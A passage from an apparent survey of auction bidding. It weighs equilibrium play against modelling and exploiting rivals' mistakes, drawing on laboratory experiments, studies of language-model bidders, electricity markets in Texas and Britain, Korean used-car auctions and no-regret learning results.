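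Level-k reasoning alone cannot explain the overbid, because with uniform values every level from 1 up bids the equilibrium amount. With other distributions, a rival who knows a bidder's level can sometimes profit.

Pezanis-Christou and Wu's own "aspired-payoff" model is an exception among the uniform-value explanations. A bidder with value v aims for the average profit it would make by paying the highest rival value whenever that value is below its own. With one rival, this target is v²/2, so the bid is v − v²/2. A bidder with value 0.5 bids 0.375, one with value 0.8 bids 0.48, and one with value 1 bids 0.50. These bids are above equilibrium at every value below 1. Because high-value bidders all bid nearly the same amount, a rival can beat them all with a bid of 0.50. For a rival with value 0.8, that bid earns 0.30, while the equilibrium bid of 0.40 earns 0.22. Averaged over all values, the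 best response earns 0.141 per round, 21% more than the 0.117 from the equilibrium rule.

A one-parameter version of this model best fit a repeated two-bidder experiment by Ockenfels and Selten, in which each subject bid for 140 rounds. Bidding a fixed share of value best fit the single-round experiments and a repeated experiment with four bidders. The laboratory evidence for exploitable overbidding therefore comes mainly from one two-bidder experiment, and the gain from exploiting it depends on how much the subjects' actual bids flatten at high values.

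### The flat-payoff objection

Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected that experimenters measured deviations by comparing bids with the equilibrium bid. He argued that subjects care about how much more money a different bid would earn, which can be very little.

For a bidder with value 0.8 who faces an equilibrium rival, bidding 0.45 instead of the equilibrium 0.40 is 12.5% too high but lowers expected profit by only 1.6%, from 0.320 to 0.315. A bid of 0.50 is 25% too high and lowers expected profit by about 6%, to 0.300. In Füllbrunn and Neugebauer's second experiment, an equilibrium bidder could expect about €0.40 per round, so a loss of 1.6% would be less than one cent. Subjects may not notice a mistake this small or care to correct it, so it is weak evidence that they are irrational.

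How much the objection explains depends on the number of bidders. With four bidders who all offer 79% of their value, each earns only about 2% less than it would by switching to the equilibrium share of 75%. With two bidders who both offer 70%, the loss is 16%, which is harder to dismiss. Flat payoffs also cannot explain why subjects overbid rather than underbid. Bidding 0.35 in the example earns exactly as much as bidding 0.45, so indifferent subjects should do both equally often.

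The objection is useful to a bidder who wants to exploit rivals, because a habit that costs a rival almost nothing may last a long time.

### A tournament of bidding programs

Neugebauer (2004), in *Bidding Strategies of Sequential First Price Auctions Programmed by Experienced Bidders*, tested how well equilibrium bidding performs against strategies that people choose after practice. Eight bidders, each wanting one item, competed for four identical lots in a series of first-price auctions. In equilibrium, a bidder offers 1/2 of its value for the first lot, then 4/7, 2/3 and 4/5 for the next three. If other bidders depart from these fractions, the equilibrium strategy is generally no longer the best response, so it lacks the protection against overbidders that the equilibrium bid has in a single auction.

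Forty-eight economics students first bid in 100 of these series, some against each other and the rest against computers that played the equilibrium. Each student then wrote down a complete strategy, with a $75 prize for the one that earned the most. None wrote down the equilibrium. Most of those who had seen prices while practising made their bids depend on earlier prices, which the equilibrium ignores.

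Neugebauer ran the programs against each other in 100,000 series for each group. He then replaced the worst program in each group with the equilibrium strategy and reran the contest.

| How the students had practised | Rank of the equilibrium | Its earnings per series, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Against each other | 5th of 8 | 0.08 less |
| Against computers, believing them to be students | 2nd of 8 | 0.61 more |
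| Against computers, knowingly | 1st of 16 | 1.37 more |
| Against computers, without seeing prices | 3rd of 16 | 1.17 more |

Average earnings were roughly 10 to 12 per series, with values between 0 and 100. The equilibrium did well against programs by students who had faced only the equilibrium, and earned 0.08 less than average against programs by students who had faced people. Neugebauer regards the second group as the most realistic and advises anyone who wants to win to practise against people instead of studying the equilibrium. But the shortfall is less than 1% of average earnings and comes from one group of eight programs.

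The four best programs from each group met in a final, and those by students who had practised against each other took the first three places. The winner was a list of bids for ranges of values and ignored prices during the contest. With a value of 80, it bid 49, 54, 59 and 69 on the four lots, where the equilibrium bids are 40, 46, 53 and 64. Its author had presumably learned from 100 series what rivals tend to bid and then fixed a rule to suit them. The program that had earned most in the winner's group reacted to prices, raising its bids to 5 above the last price whenever its value allowed. It came only 11th of 16 in the final, where it faced mostly new rivals.

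### Language models as bidders

Researchers have recently replaced the students with language models. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, updated September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues had three copies of the same model bid against each other, with uniform values and an instruction to maximise expected profit. They compared the bids with human behaviour that they reconstructed from published experiments. They measured the average distance from the equilibrium bid as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid.

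| Bidder in first-price auctions | Average distance from equilibrium | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| People (reconstructed) | 25% | Above |
| GPT-4o | 28% | Above |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | Above |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | Above |
| Llama-3-8B | 38% | Below |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | None |

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five that reasons at length before answering, played the equilibrium almost exactly, so a rival would have had almost nothing to exploit. The other four models are older, and newer reasoning models probably stray less in auctions this simple. The averages do not show whether GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini overbid by a fixed share, so it is unclear whether a rival could profit from their bids. Shah and colleagues also showed models the results of earlier auctions and found no meaningful learning.

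Language models stop resembling people in second-price auctions, where the best bid is one's value whatever rivals do, but people mostly bid more. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found in *Engineering Simplicity* that four models bid too little on average. With values of up to $49, the average shortfall was $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, $1.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. Laying out the possible outcomes of a bid roughly halved the errors, but prompting the models to think about their opponents made play worse overall.

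In first-price auctions, where bidders need to predict rivals, some language models react to feedback as people do. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, reran an experiment in which people bid more when they learn only what they missed by losing than when they also learn how much they overpaid. DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA 3.3 70B and the 14B, 32B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5 reproduced the effect. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and three smaller LLaMA and Qwen models did not. Across the study's nine experiments, even models that reproduced an effect often gave a different distribution of answers from people, so a bidder could not safely use simulated rivals to model human ones.

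More recent models show other habits in a more complex repeated auction, where they compete for customers by choosing both a product configuration and a price. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 kept a ledger of the offer it made to each customer, under a heading with an instruction not to change anything. Grok 4.1 Reasoning had stopped bidding for 16 of its 24 customers by round 40. A rival that noticed these habits could slightly undercut Claude's fixed offers or charge more to the customers Grok had stopped bidding for.

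## What rivals' mistakes are worth in real auction markets

Power companies have more reason to bid well than laboratory bidders, because a mistake can lose them thousands of dollars an hour instead of a few cents. Electricity is one of the few real markets where outsiders can check how well companies bid, because economists can estimate a power station's cost per megawatt-hour from its fuel efficiency and the price of fuel.

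### Electricity in Texas

Most electricity in Texas is sold under private contracts. In the early 2000s, the grid operator ran an hourly auction for the remaining 2–5%, to cover the gap between what companies had scheduled a day ahead and what customers used. Each company submitted a schedule of how much it would raise or cut its output at each price. The operator found the price at which supply met demand, and every seller received that price. The trade-off is similar to that in a first-price auction, though the rules differ, because a company that asks for more may raise the price but will probably sell less.

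Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, compared companies' bid schedules in the Texas electricity market with the best responses to their rivals' actual bids. Their data cover early evenings on weekdays from the market's opening in September 2001 to January 2003, leaving out times when congested power lines split the state into separate markets. They estimated each company's marginal costs from the plants it was running. They inferred its contract position, the amount of power it still owed its customers when the auction opened, from the point where its schedule crosses its marginal cost curve. A company that sells exactly what it owes gains nothing from moving the price, so it should bid its marginal cost at that quantity.

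The best response depends on k, the number of megawatts of sales a company loses when the price rises by $1. If all rivals' offers are known, k follows by subtracting them from total demand at each price. The company's best schedule then satisfies

price − cost = (sales − contract position) / k

Suppose a company has a cost of $20 per megawatt-hour and no contracts to cover. It could sell 400 megawatts at a price of $20, and each dollar above that reduces its sales by 10 megawatts. Its best schedule offers 10 megawatts for each dollar the price is above cost, so the price settles at $40 and it sells 200 megawatts. The same schedule is still best if demand is lower and the company could sell only 300 megawatts at $20. The company therefore doesn't have to predict demand, but it does have to know how strongly its rivals respond to price.

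| Megawatts offered per dollar above cost | Price | Sales (megawatts) | Hourly profit | Share of the best profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (best response) | $40.00 | 200 | $4,000 | 100% |
| 20 | $33.33 | 267 | $3,556 | 89% |
| 1 | $56.36 | 36 | $1,322 | 33% |

Most Texas companies made the mistake in the bottom row. Their schedules were so steep that they sold little even when selling more would have been profitable. Hortaçsu and Puller scored each company on a scale where 0% is what it would have earned by staying out of the auction and 100% is what it would have earned by best-responding with hindsight. The two largest companies, Reliant and TXU, scored 79% and 39%. Some smaller companies earned no more than they would have by staying out, and two earned less.

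A company cannot best-respond to bids it has not yet seen, so Hortaçsu and Puller also tested a rule that any of these companies could have followed. The operator published the combined offers of all bidders after two days. A company could subtract its own offers from the total to get its rivals' combined offers, assume they would bid the same way again, and choose its best response. The test used bids from three days earlier.

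| Company | Actual profit per hour | Profit from responding to three-day-old bids | Profit with hindsight | Share of hindsight profit earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $3,422 | $4,268 | $4,333 | 79% |
| City of Bryan | $221 | $488 | $488 | 45% |
| TXU | $1,243 | $3,056 | $3,159 | 39% |
| Calpine | $820 | $2,168 | $2,214 | 37% |
| City of Austin | $581 | $1,889 | $1,907 | 30% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | $140 | $2,356 | $2,380 | 6% |
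| Average of all 35 companies | $244 | $1,193 | $1,204 | 20% |

The simple rule earned 99% of the profit available with hindsight, nearly five times what the companies earned. Rivals' schedules changed so little in three days that old bids were almost as useful as current ones.

This is strong evidence that companies could have built a usable model of their rivals, but it does not show that modelling beats the equilibrium. Hortaçsu and Puller did not calculate what an equilibrium bidder would have earned against these rivals. Such a bidder would have expected the other companies to respond to price more than they did, and would have offered too much, as in the middle row of the first table. In that made-up case it still earns 89% of the best profit. A company like Guadalupe might therefore have made most of the gain by bidding sensibly, even without a model. The test also changes only one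 company's bids at a time. If many companies had adopted the rule, each would have faced tougher competition than the old bids implied.

### Why companies left the money

Hortaçsu and Puller think many companies found good bidding too expensive. One market participant told them that even a simple trading operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run, and the running cost alone is $114 for every hour of the year. Mirant Wichita Falls could have gained about $98 an hour from the simple rule, so it had no reason to spend that much. Guadalupe's bidding is harder to explain, because it could have gained about $2,200 an hour, enough to cover the running costs in two hours each weekday.

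Coarse bidding explains only part of the loss. The rules allowed 40 price points per schedule, and TXU used about 13 on average. TXU earned 60% of what a best response limited to 12 evenly spaced prices would have earned.

Performance improved by about 10 percentage points a year, which Hortaçsu and Puller call slow by the standards of laboratory experiments. Several companies told them that they lacked the resources to review how well they had bid. The auction was also a small part of the companies' business. Assuming they did as well as possible on their contracts, they earned an average of 80% of their possible overall profit.

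Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, returned to Texas to estimate how each company reasoned. They used a cognitive hierarchy model, which is similar to level-k except that each bidder believes its rivals are a mixture of all the lower levels, rather than all one level below. If the companies at the lowest level hardly take part in the auction, a company one level up expects rivals who barely respond to price, so it asks for a large markup and offers little. Companies at higher levels expect more competition and offer more.

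Researchers usually cannot estimate a company's level of reasoning from bids alone, because high costs and poor reasoning can lead to the same bid schedule. Hortaçsu and colleagues also had cost data for Texas, and found that a company's size and its managers' education affected its level. A rival could use an estimated level to predict how a company will bid after the market changes, when old bids are a poor guide. Hortaçsu and colleagues used their estimates to simulate mergers, and found that a merger can make production cheaper, despite leaving fewer competitors, if it raises the level at which a company bids.

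### A new market in Britain

The Texas data stop after 17 months, but *Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) follows a British market for its first six years. National Grid, which runs the transmission network, has to keep the frequency of the electricity supply close to 50 hertz, so it takes fine control of some generating units, which causes them extra wear. Until November 2005 it paid a fixed price for this service, known as frequency response. From then on, companies bid a price for each unit every month, and National Grid paid that price whenever it used the unit. When companies chose their bids for the next month, they could see every rival's bids up to the current month.

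This is close to a repeated first-price reverse auction, except that the lowest bidder does not win all the business. National Grid often prefers a more expensive unit that it can control more precisely or that is already running at a convenient level. Doraszelski and colleagues estimate that a unit that raises its bid by 10% loses about 14% of its sales.

| Period | Average price per megawatt-hour | Units changing their bid each month | Typical change |
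|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 to February 2007 | Rose from £3.1 to £7.2 | 4 in 10 | £1 to £3 |
| March 2007 to May 2009 | Fell to £4.8 | 3 in 10 | About £1 |
| June 2009 to October 2011 | Between £4.3 and £5.1 | 3 in 10 | About £0.5 |

Drax, the largest seller, hired a trader for this market in 2006, and within a year its revenue from it had more than tripled. Its rising bids drove the peak in early 2007. Barking and Seabank, two stations that had priced themselves out of the market, then cut their bids sharply and took business from Drax. At the end of 2007, Drax raised its bid for exactly two months, long enough for its rivals to see the increase and follow. None of them did, and Drax lowered its bid again.

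Doraszelski and colleagues tested whether models of learning could predict these bids. In their models, a company expects its rivals to bid as they did in some past month, with recent months more likely. Each month it also re-estimates how sensitive National Grid is to price, then makes the best response. They compared these models with an equilibrium in which companies know one another's costs, a stronger assumption than the priors of a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The table shows each model's error in predicting the average price, per megawatt-hour, if companies were still learning about price sensitivity.

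| Model of how companies bid | Average error, 2007–2009 | Average error, 2009–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to last month's bids | £0.28 | £0.15 |
| Best response to past bids, halving the weight with each month of age | £0.27 | £0.15 |
| Best response to past bids, all weighted equally | £0.44 | £0.24 |
| Equilibrium | £0.42 | £0.17 |

While prices were falling, the models that relied on recent bids had about a third less error than the equilibrium. A model that gave old and new bids the same weight did no better than the equilibrium, because its forecasts of rivals' bids still reflected the peak. Once prices had settled, the equilibrium did almost as well as the best learning models. This is partly a result of the method, because Doraszelski and colleagues estimated companies' costs by assuming that companies made no systematic mistakes in the settled period. They did not model the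 first 16 months, when some companies were experimenting.

Predicting rivals better would not have earned the companies much. For each of the ten largest, Doraszelski and colleagues worked out the bids that would have been best with hindsight. Actual bids were on average 8% to 24% away from these, but the lost profit was only 0.5% to 8.2%. In total the ten lost about £6 million on £219 million of profit, or roughly 3%, which is the most a perfect model of rivals and demand could have added.

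The loss is small because sales respond smoothly to the bid. A unit with the average estimated cost of £1.40 earns the most by bidding about £3.68 if its sales fall by about 1.6% for each 1% increase in its bid. Bidding 20% too much loses 1.4% of the profit, and bidding 20% too little loses 2.9%. This is Harrison's flat-payoff objection in a real market. RWE changed its bids in only 15 of the 72 months and lost about £770,000 over the six years. Doraszelski and colleagues doubt that this loss would have justified hiring someone full-time to study the market.

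### Used cars in Korea

Between 2003 and 2007, a Korean rental-car company sold its old cars to dealers in two-minute online auctions. A dealer could bid as often as it liked but learned only whether its bid was currently the highest. The highest bidder won and paid its bid. *Explaining Early Bidding in Informationally-Restricted, Ascending-Bid Auctions* (Cho, Paarsch and Rust, 2024) studies these auctions because the dealers' behaviour did not fit the equilibrium.

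In the one equilibrium the researchers could describe, every dealer waits until the last second and then bids as in a sealed first-price auction. Nobody gains by bidding earlier, because there is nothing to learn while everyone else is waiting. Real dealers started early. In more than half of the auctions, the winner had raised their bid in small steps, and a single bid in the last two seconds won only about 5% of auctions. In one auction, a dealer bid $14,690 after 1.3 seconds, and nobody else went above $7,210.

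Other equilibria might involve early bidding, but Cho and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute one, because that would mean tracking how every dealer revises its beliefs about the number of rivals and their values, second by second. They prove that in a version with two bidders, two rounds and uniformly distributed values, no symmetric equilibrium has early bids that reveal values. A bidder who thinks it is ahead bids less in the second round, so each would rather appear to be behind.

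They therefore made the simpler assumption that each dealer knows from experience how the highest bid tends to rise over the two minutes and best-responds to that, but is sometimes distracted or finds it a nuisance to type a new bid. They fitted this model to 533 auctions of Hyundai Avantes and estimated what each car was worth to each dealer. The model came fairly close on final bids but predicted first bids more than $1,000 too low on average.

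Next they built a bidding algorithm from the same model, without the distraction or the effort of typing. They replaced one dealer at a time with it, kept the other dealers' bids unchanged, and replayed the auctions. The winner's average profit rose from $659 to $1,500. The algorithm won 393 auctions, compared with 533 for the dealers it replaced, but it earned much more from each. Average prices also rose, from $5,824 to $5,923. The table shows some of the dealers' average profits over all the auctions they entered.

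| Dealer | Auctions entered | Won by the dealer | Won by the algorithm | Dealer's profit per auction | Algorithm's profit per auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | 20.2% | 22.1% | $237 | $470 |
| 8 | 315 | 10.8% | 7.6% | $35 | $138 |
| 9 | 323 | 9.9% | 33.7% | $159 | $1,008 |
| 11 | 361 | 9.7% | 6.3% | $29 | $125 |
| 23 | 148 | 21.6% | 6.8% | $109 | $86 |
| 32 | 86 | 33.7% | 2.3% | $61 | $23 |

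Of the 18 dealers for whom Cho and colleagues list results, 15 would have earned more by using the algorithm.

These gains are less certain than the Texas ones because they depend on values that nobody observed. In one auction, a dealer bid $5,500 and lost to a bid of $5,550. The model puts that dealer's value at $8,449, so when the algorithm takes over and wins with $6,348 in the last second, it makes a profit of $2,101. If the car was worth $6,000 to the dealer, the algorithm lost $348. The model also failed to explain the dealers' early bids, which is a reason to doubt the values it infers from them. As in Texas, the gains are measured against what people did, not against equilibrium bidding. A dealer who bid the sealed-bid equilibrium price at the last second might have made much of the same gain.

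Cho and colleagues also simulated auctions in which every bidder uses the algorithm. Early bidding disappears because there are no careless early bids left to learn from, and the auction becomes a sealed first-price auction. Prices are 3% higher than those the company actually received. The car always goes to the dealer who values it most, whereas the real auctions achieved about 85% of the highest possible value.

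The paper reports that bidders' profits also rise in this simulation, by 283%. However, it reports the same increase for second-price auctions, in which prices would have been 12% higher than in reality. Each car goes to the same dealer in both cases, so higher prices must mean lower profits, and the two profit figures cannot both be right. The price result matters more to a bidder deciding whether to exploit its rivals, because it shows that an algorithm that profits from careless bidders loses that profit once the others adopt it too.

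### Inferring values without assuming equilibrium

Economists who study search advertising have found a way to estimate bidders' values with weaker assumptions. Search engines auction the slots beside their results, and an advertiser typically pays just enough to keep its position. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015), Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos assumed only that advertisers had low regret, meaning that no fixed bid would have earned them much more than their actual bids did.

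Suppose an advertiser bids 50 cents all week and gets 100 clicks for $40. From rivals' bids, a researcher works out that a bid of 70 cents would have brought 150 clicks for $75, and a bid of 30 cents would have brought 60 clicks for $15. Let v be what a click is worth to the advertiser, in dollars. With no regret, the advertiser cannot have preferred either alternative:

100v − 40 ≥ 150v − 75, so v ≤ 0.70

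100v − 40 ≥ 60v − 15, so v ≥ 0.625

A click is therefore worth between 62.5 and 70 cents. If the advertiser's regret could be as high as $2, the range widens to 57.5 to 74 cents. Using data from Microsoft's search engine, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos found that advertisers typically bid about 60% of their inferred values.

A bidder could use the same calculation on its rivals. Noti and Syrgkanis tested how well it predicts bids, also using Microsoft's data, in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2021). Methods based on low regret predicted advertisers' later bids better than methods that assumed advertisers were always best-responding. The low-regret methods did about as well as standard machine-learning forecasts when the market stayed the same, and clearly better when conditions had changed since the training period.

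### When in a market's life modelling pays

In the British market, the advantage of modelling rivals shrank as bidders learned. When prices began to fall, predictions based on last month's bids were about £0.37 closer to the actual price than equilibrium predictions, assuming companies already knew how sensitive National Grid was to price. This advantage shrank by about a penny a month and was almost gone 27 months later. It averaged £0.02 in the settled period.

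Companies' mistakes also became harder to predict. Doraszelski and colleagues measured how much more a company would have earned from a slightly different bid, and how much of that error carried over into the next month. Among units that had just changed their bid, 39% carried over in the first 16 months, 13% while prices were falling, and 3%, which is indistinguishable from zero, after that. In that last period, a rival hoping to profit from mistakes had to look for companies that had stopped revising their bids, since those companies repeated their errors.

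The best time to model rivals was probably after they had formed habits but before they had corrected them. In the first months, bids were furthest from equilibrium, but companies were experimenting so much that last month's bids were a poor guide to next month's. Once rivals had corrected their habits, bids stayed close to equilibrium even when conditions changed, as in July 2010, when National Grid nearly doubled the amount of frequency response it bought under separate long-term contracts.

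Some markets take longer than four years to settle. In Texas, the average company earned a fifth of its possible profit and was improving by about 10 percentage points a year, so at that rate it would have needed about eight years to earn the full amount. Cho and colleagues found no relationship between the number of auctions a Korean dealer had entered and its expected earnings. The dealers learned almost nothing about rivals' bids from each auction, whereas the British companies saw every bid, which may explain some of the difference. It cannot explain the slow improvement in Texas, where bidders could work out their rivals' combined offers but many apparently did not think it worth the trouble.

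Kasberger and Woodward (2025) argue that equilibrium analysis does not apply to large auctions that happen rarely, follow soon after deregulation or come after a big shock. That does not make exploitation a good alternative in rare auctions, where a bidder has little data for modeling its rivals. When auctions are frequent, a bidder can measure the gain from exploitation before risking any money, using a test like the one in Texas. For each recent round, it can calculate the best response to rivals' bids from a few rounds earlier, then compare the profit that response would have earned with the profit from the equilibrium bid.

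## Building a model from earlier rounds, and how such agents have fared

The Texas companies could work out their rivals' combined offers at every price, so they could learn almost everything they needed from a single past auction. Most bidders learn much less. Some advertising exchanges report the highest rival bid after every auction, many sellers publish only the winning bid, and others tell each bidder only whether it won.

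### What earlier rounds reveal

When the seller publishes only the winning bid, a bidder sees its rival's bid only when it loses. Suppose a bidder with value 0.8 keeps bidding 0.40 against an equilibrium rival, whose bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.50. The bidder loses a fifth of the rounds and sees only rival bids between 0.40 and 0.50. These average 0.45, but the rival's true average is 0.25. The bidder can partly correct this overestimate by counting each win as a rival bid below 0.40. It then knows that 0.40 wins 80% of the time, but not whether 0.30 would win often or hardly ever.

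To learn what its rivals bid, an agent has to bid low and risk losing. Han, Zhou and Weissman (2020), in *Optimal No-regret Learning in Repeated First-price Auctions*, start with the simplest plan. The bidder bids zero for a while, sees the highest rival bid each time, and then best-responds to those bids for the remaining rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the best trial length is roughly 460 rounds, during which the bidder makes no profit.

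They then show how to do better. A losing bid of 0.20 reveals the rival's exact bid, and a winning one reveals that the rival bid less than 0.20. Either way, the bidder learns whether 0.30, 0.40 or any other higher bid would have won. The best bid also never falls as the bidder's value rises, so the bidder can use rounds in which the item is worth little, when it would bid low anyway, to learn how to bid when the item is worth more.

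A bidder who learns only whether it won or lost can still apply a result at one item value to other values. If a bid of 0.30 lost when the item was worth 0.8, it would also have lost when the item was worth 0.6. Balseiro and Golrezaei (2018), in *Contextual Bandits with Cross-learning*, built algorithms that share results across values in this way. The regret of these algorithms does not grow with the number of possible values, whereas the regret guarantee for the best standard algorithms is about seven times worse with 50 possible values than with one. In simulations on data from a first-price advertising exchange, the new algorithms beat the standard ones.

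The table shows how fast total regret must grow with the number of rounds, T, if rivals' bids always come from the same distribution. The middle column follows the summary in *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity*, and the last column comes from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues. They study bidders like advertisers, who find out what a slot was worth only if they win it and see who clicks.

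| What the bidder learns after each auction | Regret if it knows its own value | Regret if it learns its value only by winning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rival bid, always | √T | √T |
| Winning bid only | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Only whether it won | T^(2/3) | T in the worst case |

Leaving out constants, √T is 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and T^(2/3) is about 464, or 0.05 per round. In the last column, a seller who publishes only the winning bid slows learning because the bidder never sees both its value and the highest rival bid in the same round. It learns only the value if it wins and only the rival bid if it loses. The worst case in the bottom row arises when one exact bid is much better than those just above and below it, so the bidder may never find it. If values and rival bids are spread out smoothly, the rate improves to T^(2/3).

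### Filling in the bids nobody saw

A bidder can also estimate the bids it doesn't see. Suppose a rival always bids 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, the seller publishes only the winning bid, and the bidder has offered 0.2 in ten rounds and 0.4 in ten others.

| Own bid | Rounds won | Rounds lost to 0.3 | Rounds lost to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Of the six rival bids it has seen, four were 0.5, so a careless bidder would conclude that this rival usually bids high. The six wins at 0.2 must have been against bids of 0.1. The eight wins at 0.4 could have been against 0.1 or 0.3. Expectation maximisation, a standard method for incomplete data, divides them up by repeated guessing:

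1. Guess that 0.1 and 0.3 are equally likely, and split the eight wins four and four.
2. Count the bids. The rival now seems to have bid 0.1 ten times, 0.3 six times and 0.5 four times.
3. Split the eight wins again in the new ratio of ten to six, which gives five and three. The counts become 11, 5 and 4.
4. Repeat until the counts stop changing. They settle at 12, 4 and 4.

The rival therefore bids 0.5 about 20% of the time. Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for patients who outlive a study, gives the same answer in one step. The rival bid below 0.4 in 16 of the 20 rounds. In eight of those 16, the bidder could tell 0.1 from 0.3, and the rival bid 0.1 in six. Multiplying 16/20 by 6/8 gives an estimated 60% of bids at 0.1, or 12 rounds in 20. *No-regret Learning in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2022) uses techniques from survival analysis for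 bidders with limited budgets who see only winning bids. Its regret guarantee grows as T^(7/12), compared with √T for bidders who always see the highest rival bid.

In the 1990s, the program by Boutilier, Goldszmidt and Sabata used expectation maximisation for first-price auctions. Jiang and Leyton-Brown applied the same method to the harder case of eBay, where bidders enter a maximum and the site bids on their behalf. The site does not reveal the winner's maximum, and it does not record anyone who arrives after the price has passed what they would pay. In one of their examples, seven people want the item but the site records only three bid amounts.

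The method starts by guessing the distributions of the number of bidders and of their bids. It then simulates the unseen bids for each past auction, throws out simulations that contradict the record, and re-estimates both distributions from the completed data. It repeats the simulation and re-estimation until the estimates settle.

The method was tested on simulated auctions with about 42 potential bidders each. A program had to use the records of 40 auctions to work out how to bid in a series of eight. Ignoring the hidden bids made rivals look stronger than they were, mainly because the missing bids were mostly low. A buyer who overestimates its rivals expects little from later auctions and so bids too much in the current one. The program that accounted for hidden bids fell short of the best possible bidding by 1/56 as much as the one that ignored them, and by 1/390 as much when both could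 also see early bids in the later auctions.

These figures come from conditions that favor the correction, because the simulated bidders behaved exactly as the method assumes and both programs knew the type of distribution. In another simulation, where neither program knew the type, the corrected estimates were still clearly closer to the truth, but the bids based on them did not earn significantly more.

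Jiang and Leyton-Brown also collected 60 eBay auctions of PlayStation 2 consoles from March 2005. To check the estimates, they deleted the top recorded bid from each auction and treated the next one as hidden. The corrected program earned significantly more, although its estimate of the highest rival bid fitted no better. A model's fit to past bids is therefore only a rough guide to how much money it will make. In these experiments, bidding too high cost more than bidding too low, but the usual measures of fit give the two errors equal weight.

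### How many rounds a model needs

Suppose a bidder sees the highest rival bid in every round and estimates the chance of winning with each bid from the share of past rounds it would have won. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a result in statistics, limits the error. After n rounds, with 95% confidence, the estimate is within

√(ln 40 / 2n) ≈ 1.36/√n

of the true probability at every possible bid at once. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. As shown earlier, an error of e lowers the profit of a bidder with value v by at most 2 × e × v. The table applies this to a bidder with value 0.8, who would earn 0.32 per round at the two-bidder equilibrium.

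| Rounds observed | Largest error in the chance of winning | Most the bidder can lose per round |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

After 50 rounds, the guarantee is almost worthless. Averaged over all values, the error is the most a bidder can lose by using the estimated model instead of a perfect one. Modelling is therefore sure to beat the equilibrium bid once the error is smaller than a perfect model's gain, which depends on how badly the rival plays. Against the round-number rival, who bids only 0.25 or 0.50, a perfect model gains 0.0625 per round over the equilibrium bid, so about 470 rounds are enough. Against a rival who bids 40% of its value, it gains only 0.01, so more than 18,000 rounds are needed. An advertiser might see that many auctions in a day, but a contractor who bids once a month would need 39 years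 even for the round-number rival.

Actual losses are usually much smaller than these limits. A bidder with value 0.8 facing the round-number rival makes the wrong choice only if at least 55% of the bids it has seen were low. After 50 rounds this happens 24% of the time, and each wrong choice costs 0.025, so the average loss is 0.006 per round. After 1,000 rounds it happens 0.2% of the time.

A bidder needs less data if it makes stronger assumptions about its rival. If it assumes that the rival's value is uniform and that the rival bids a fixed share of it, the highest bid seen in 20 rounds is on average within 5% of that share. But against the round-number rival, whose highest bid is 0.50, the bidder would conclude that the rival bids half its value, choose the equilibrium bid of 0.40, and earn 0.20 instead of 0.30. In Jiang and Leyton-Brown's eBay test, however, programs that assumed a standard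 bell-shaped distribution earned about as much as programs that did not.

Equilibrium bidders also need data unless they already know the prior. *Learning Utilities and Equilibria in Non-Truthful Auctions* (Fu and Lin, 2020) shows that the number of observations needed to find all approximate equilibria of a first-price auction grows in proportion to the number of bidders and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error in profit. *Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions* (2025) gives a nearly matching lower bound for the underlying task of estimating profits. Each observation is a draw of every bidder's value, which is harder to obtain than a bid. The limits above for an opponent model, however, hold only while rivals keep bidding as they did before.

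### The delivery-job tournament

The delivery market described earlier, in which two companies compete for parcel jobs, is a good test of modelling because nobody can compute its equilibrium. In 2025, Danassis and Naman Goel ran tournaments there with 57 bidding programs. Students on a 2020 course wrote 12 of them, staff at the same university wrote five simple ones for comparison, and language models wrote the other 40. The programs played 38,304 matches of 50 jobs each on simplified road maps of four countries. Every pair played twice per tournament, swapping companies for the second match so that neither benefited from having the better vans.

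| Program | How it bids | Matches won |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Cost of doing the job alone with one van | 33% |
| Honest | What the job adds to its own costs | 45% |
| Fixed bid | Average cost of ten random jobs, for every job | 69% |
| Opponent model | Its own cost or the rival's estimated cost, whichever is higher | 72% |
| Opponent model with a gradual start | The same, but moves from average costs to actual costs during the match | 74% |
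| Best student program | Its own design | 97% |

The program estimates the rival's cost for each job by tracking which jobs the rival has won and planning routes for an imaginary fleet with the same vans as its own. It does not use the rival's bids, even though both companies see them after every round. The program then bids its own cost or the rival's estimated cost, whichever is higher. If a job would cost the company 60 and the rival an estimated 100, it bids 100. If the costs are reversed, it also bids 100 and probably loses the job, but it never works at a loss.

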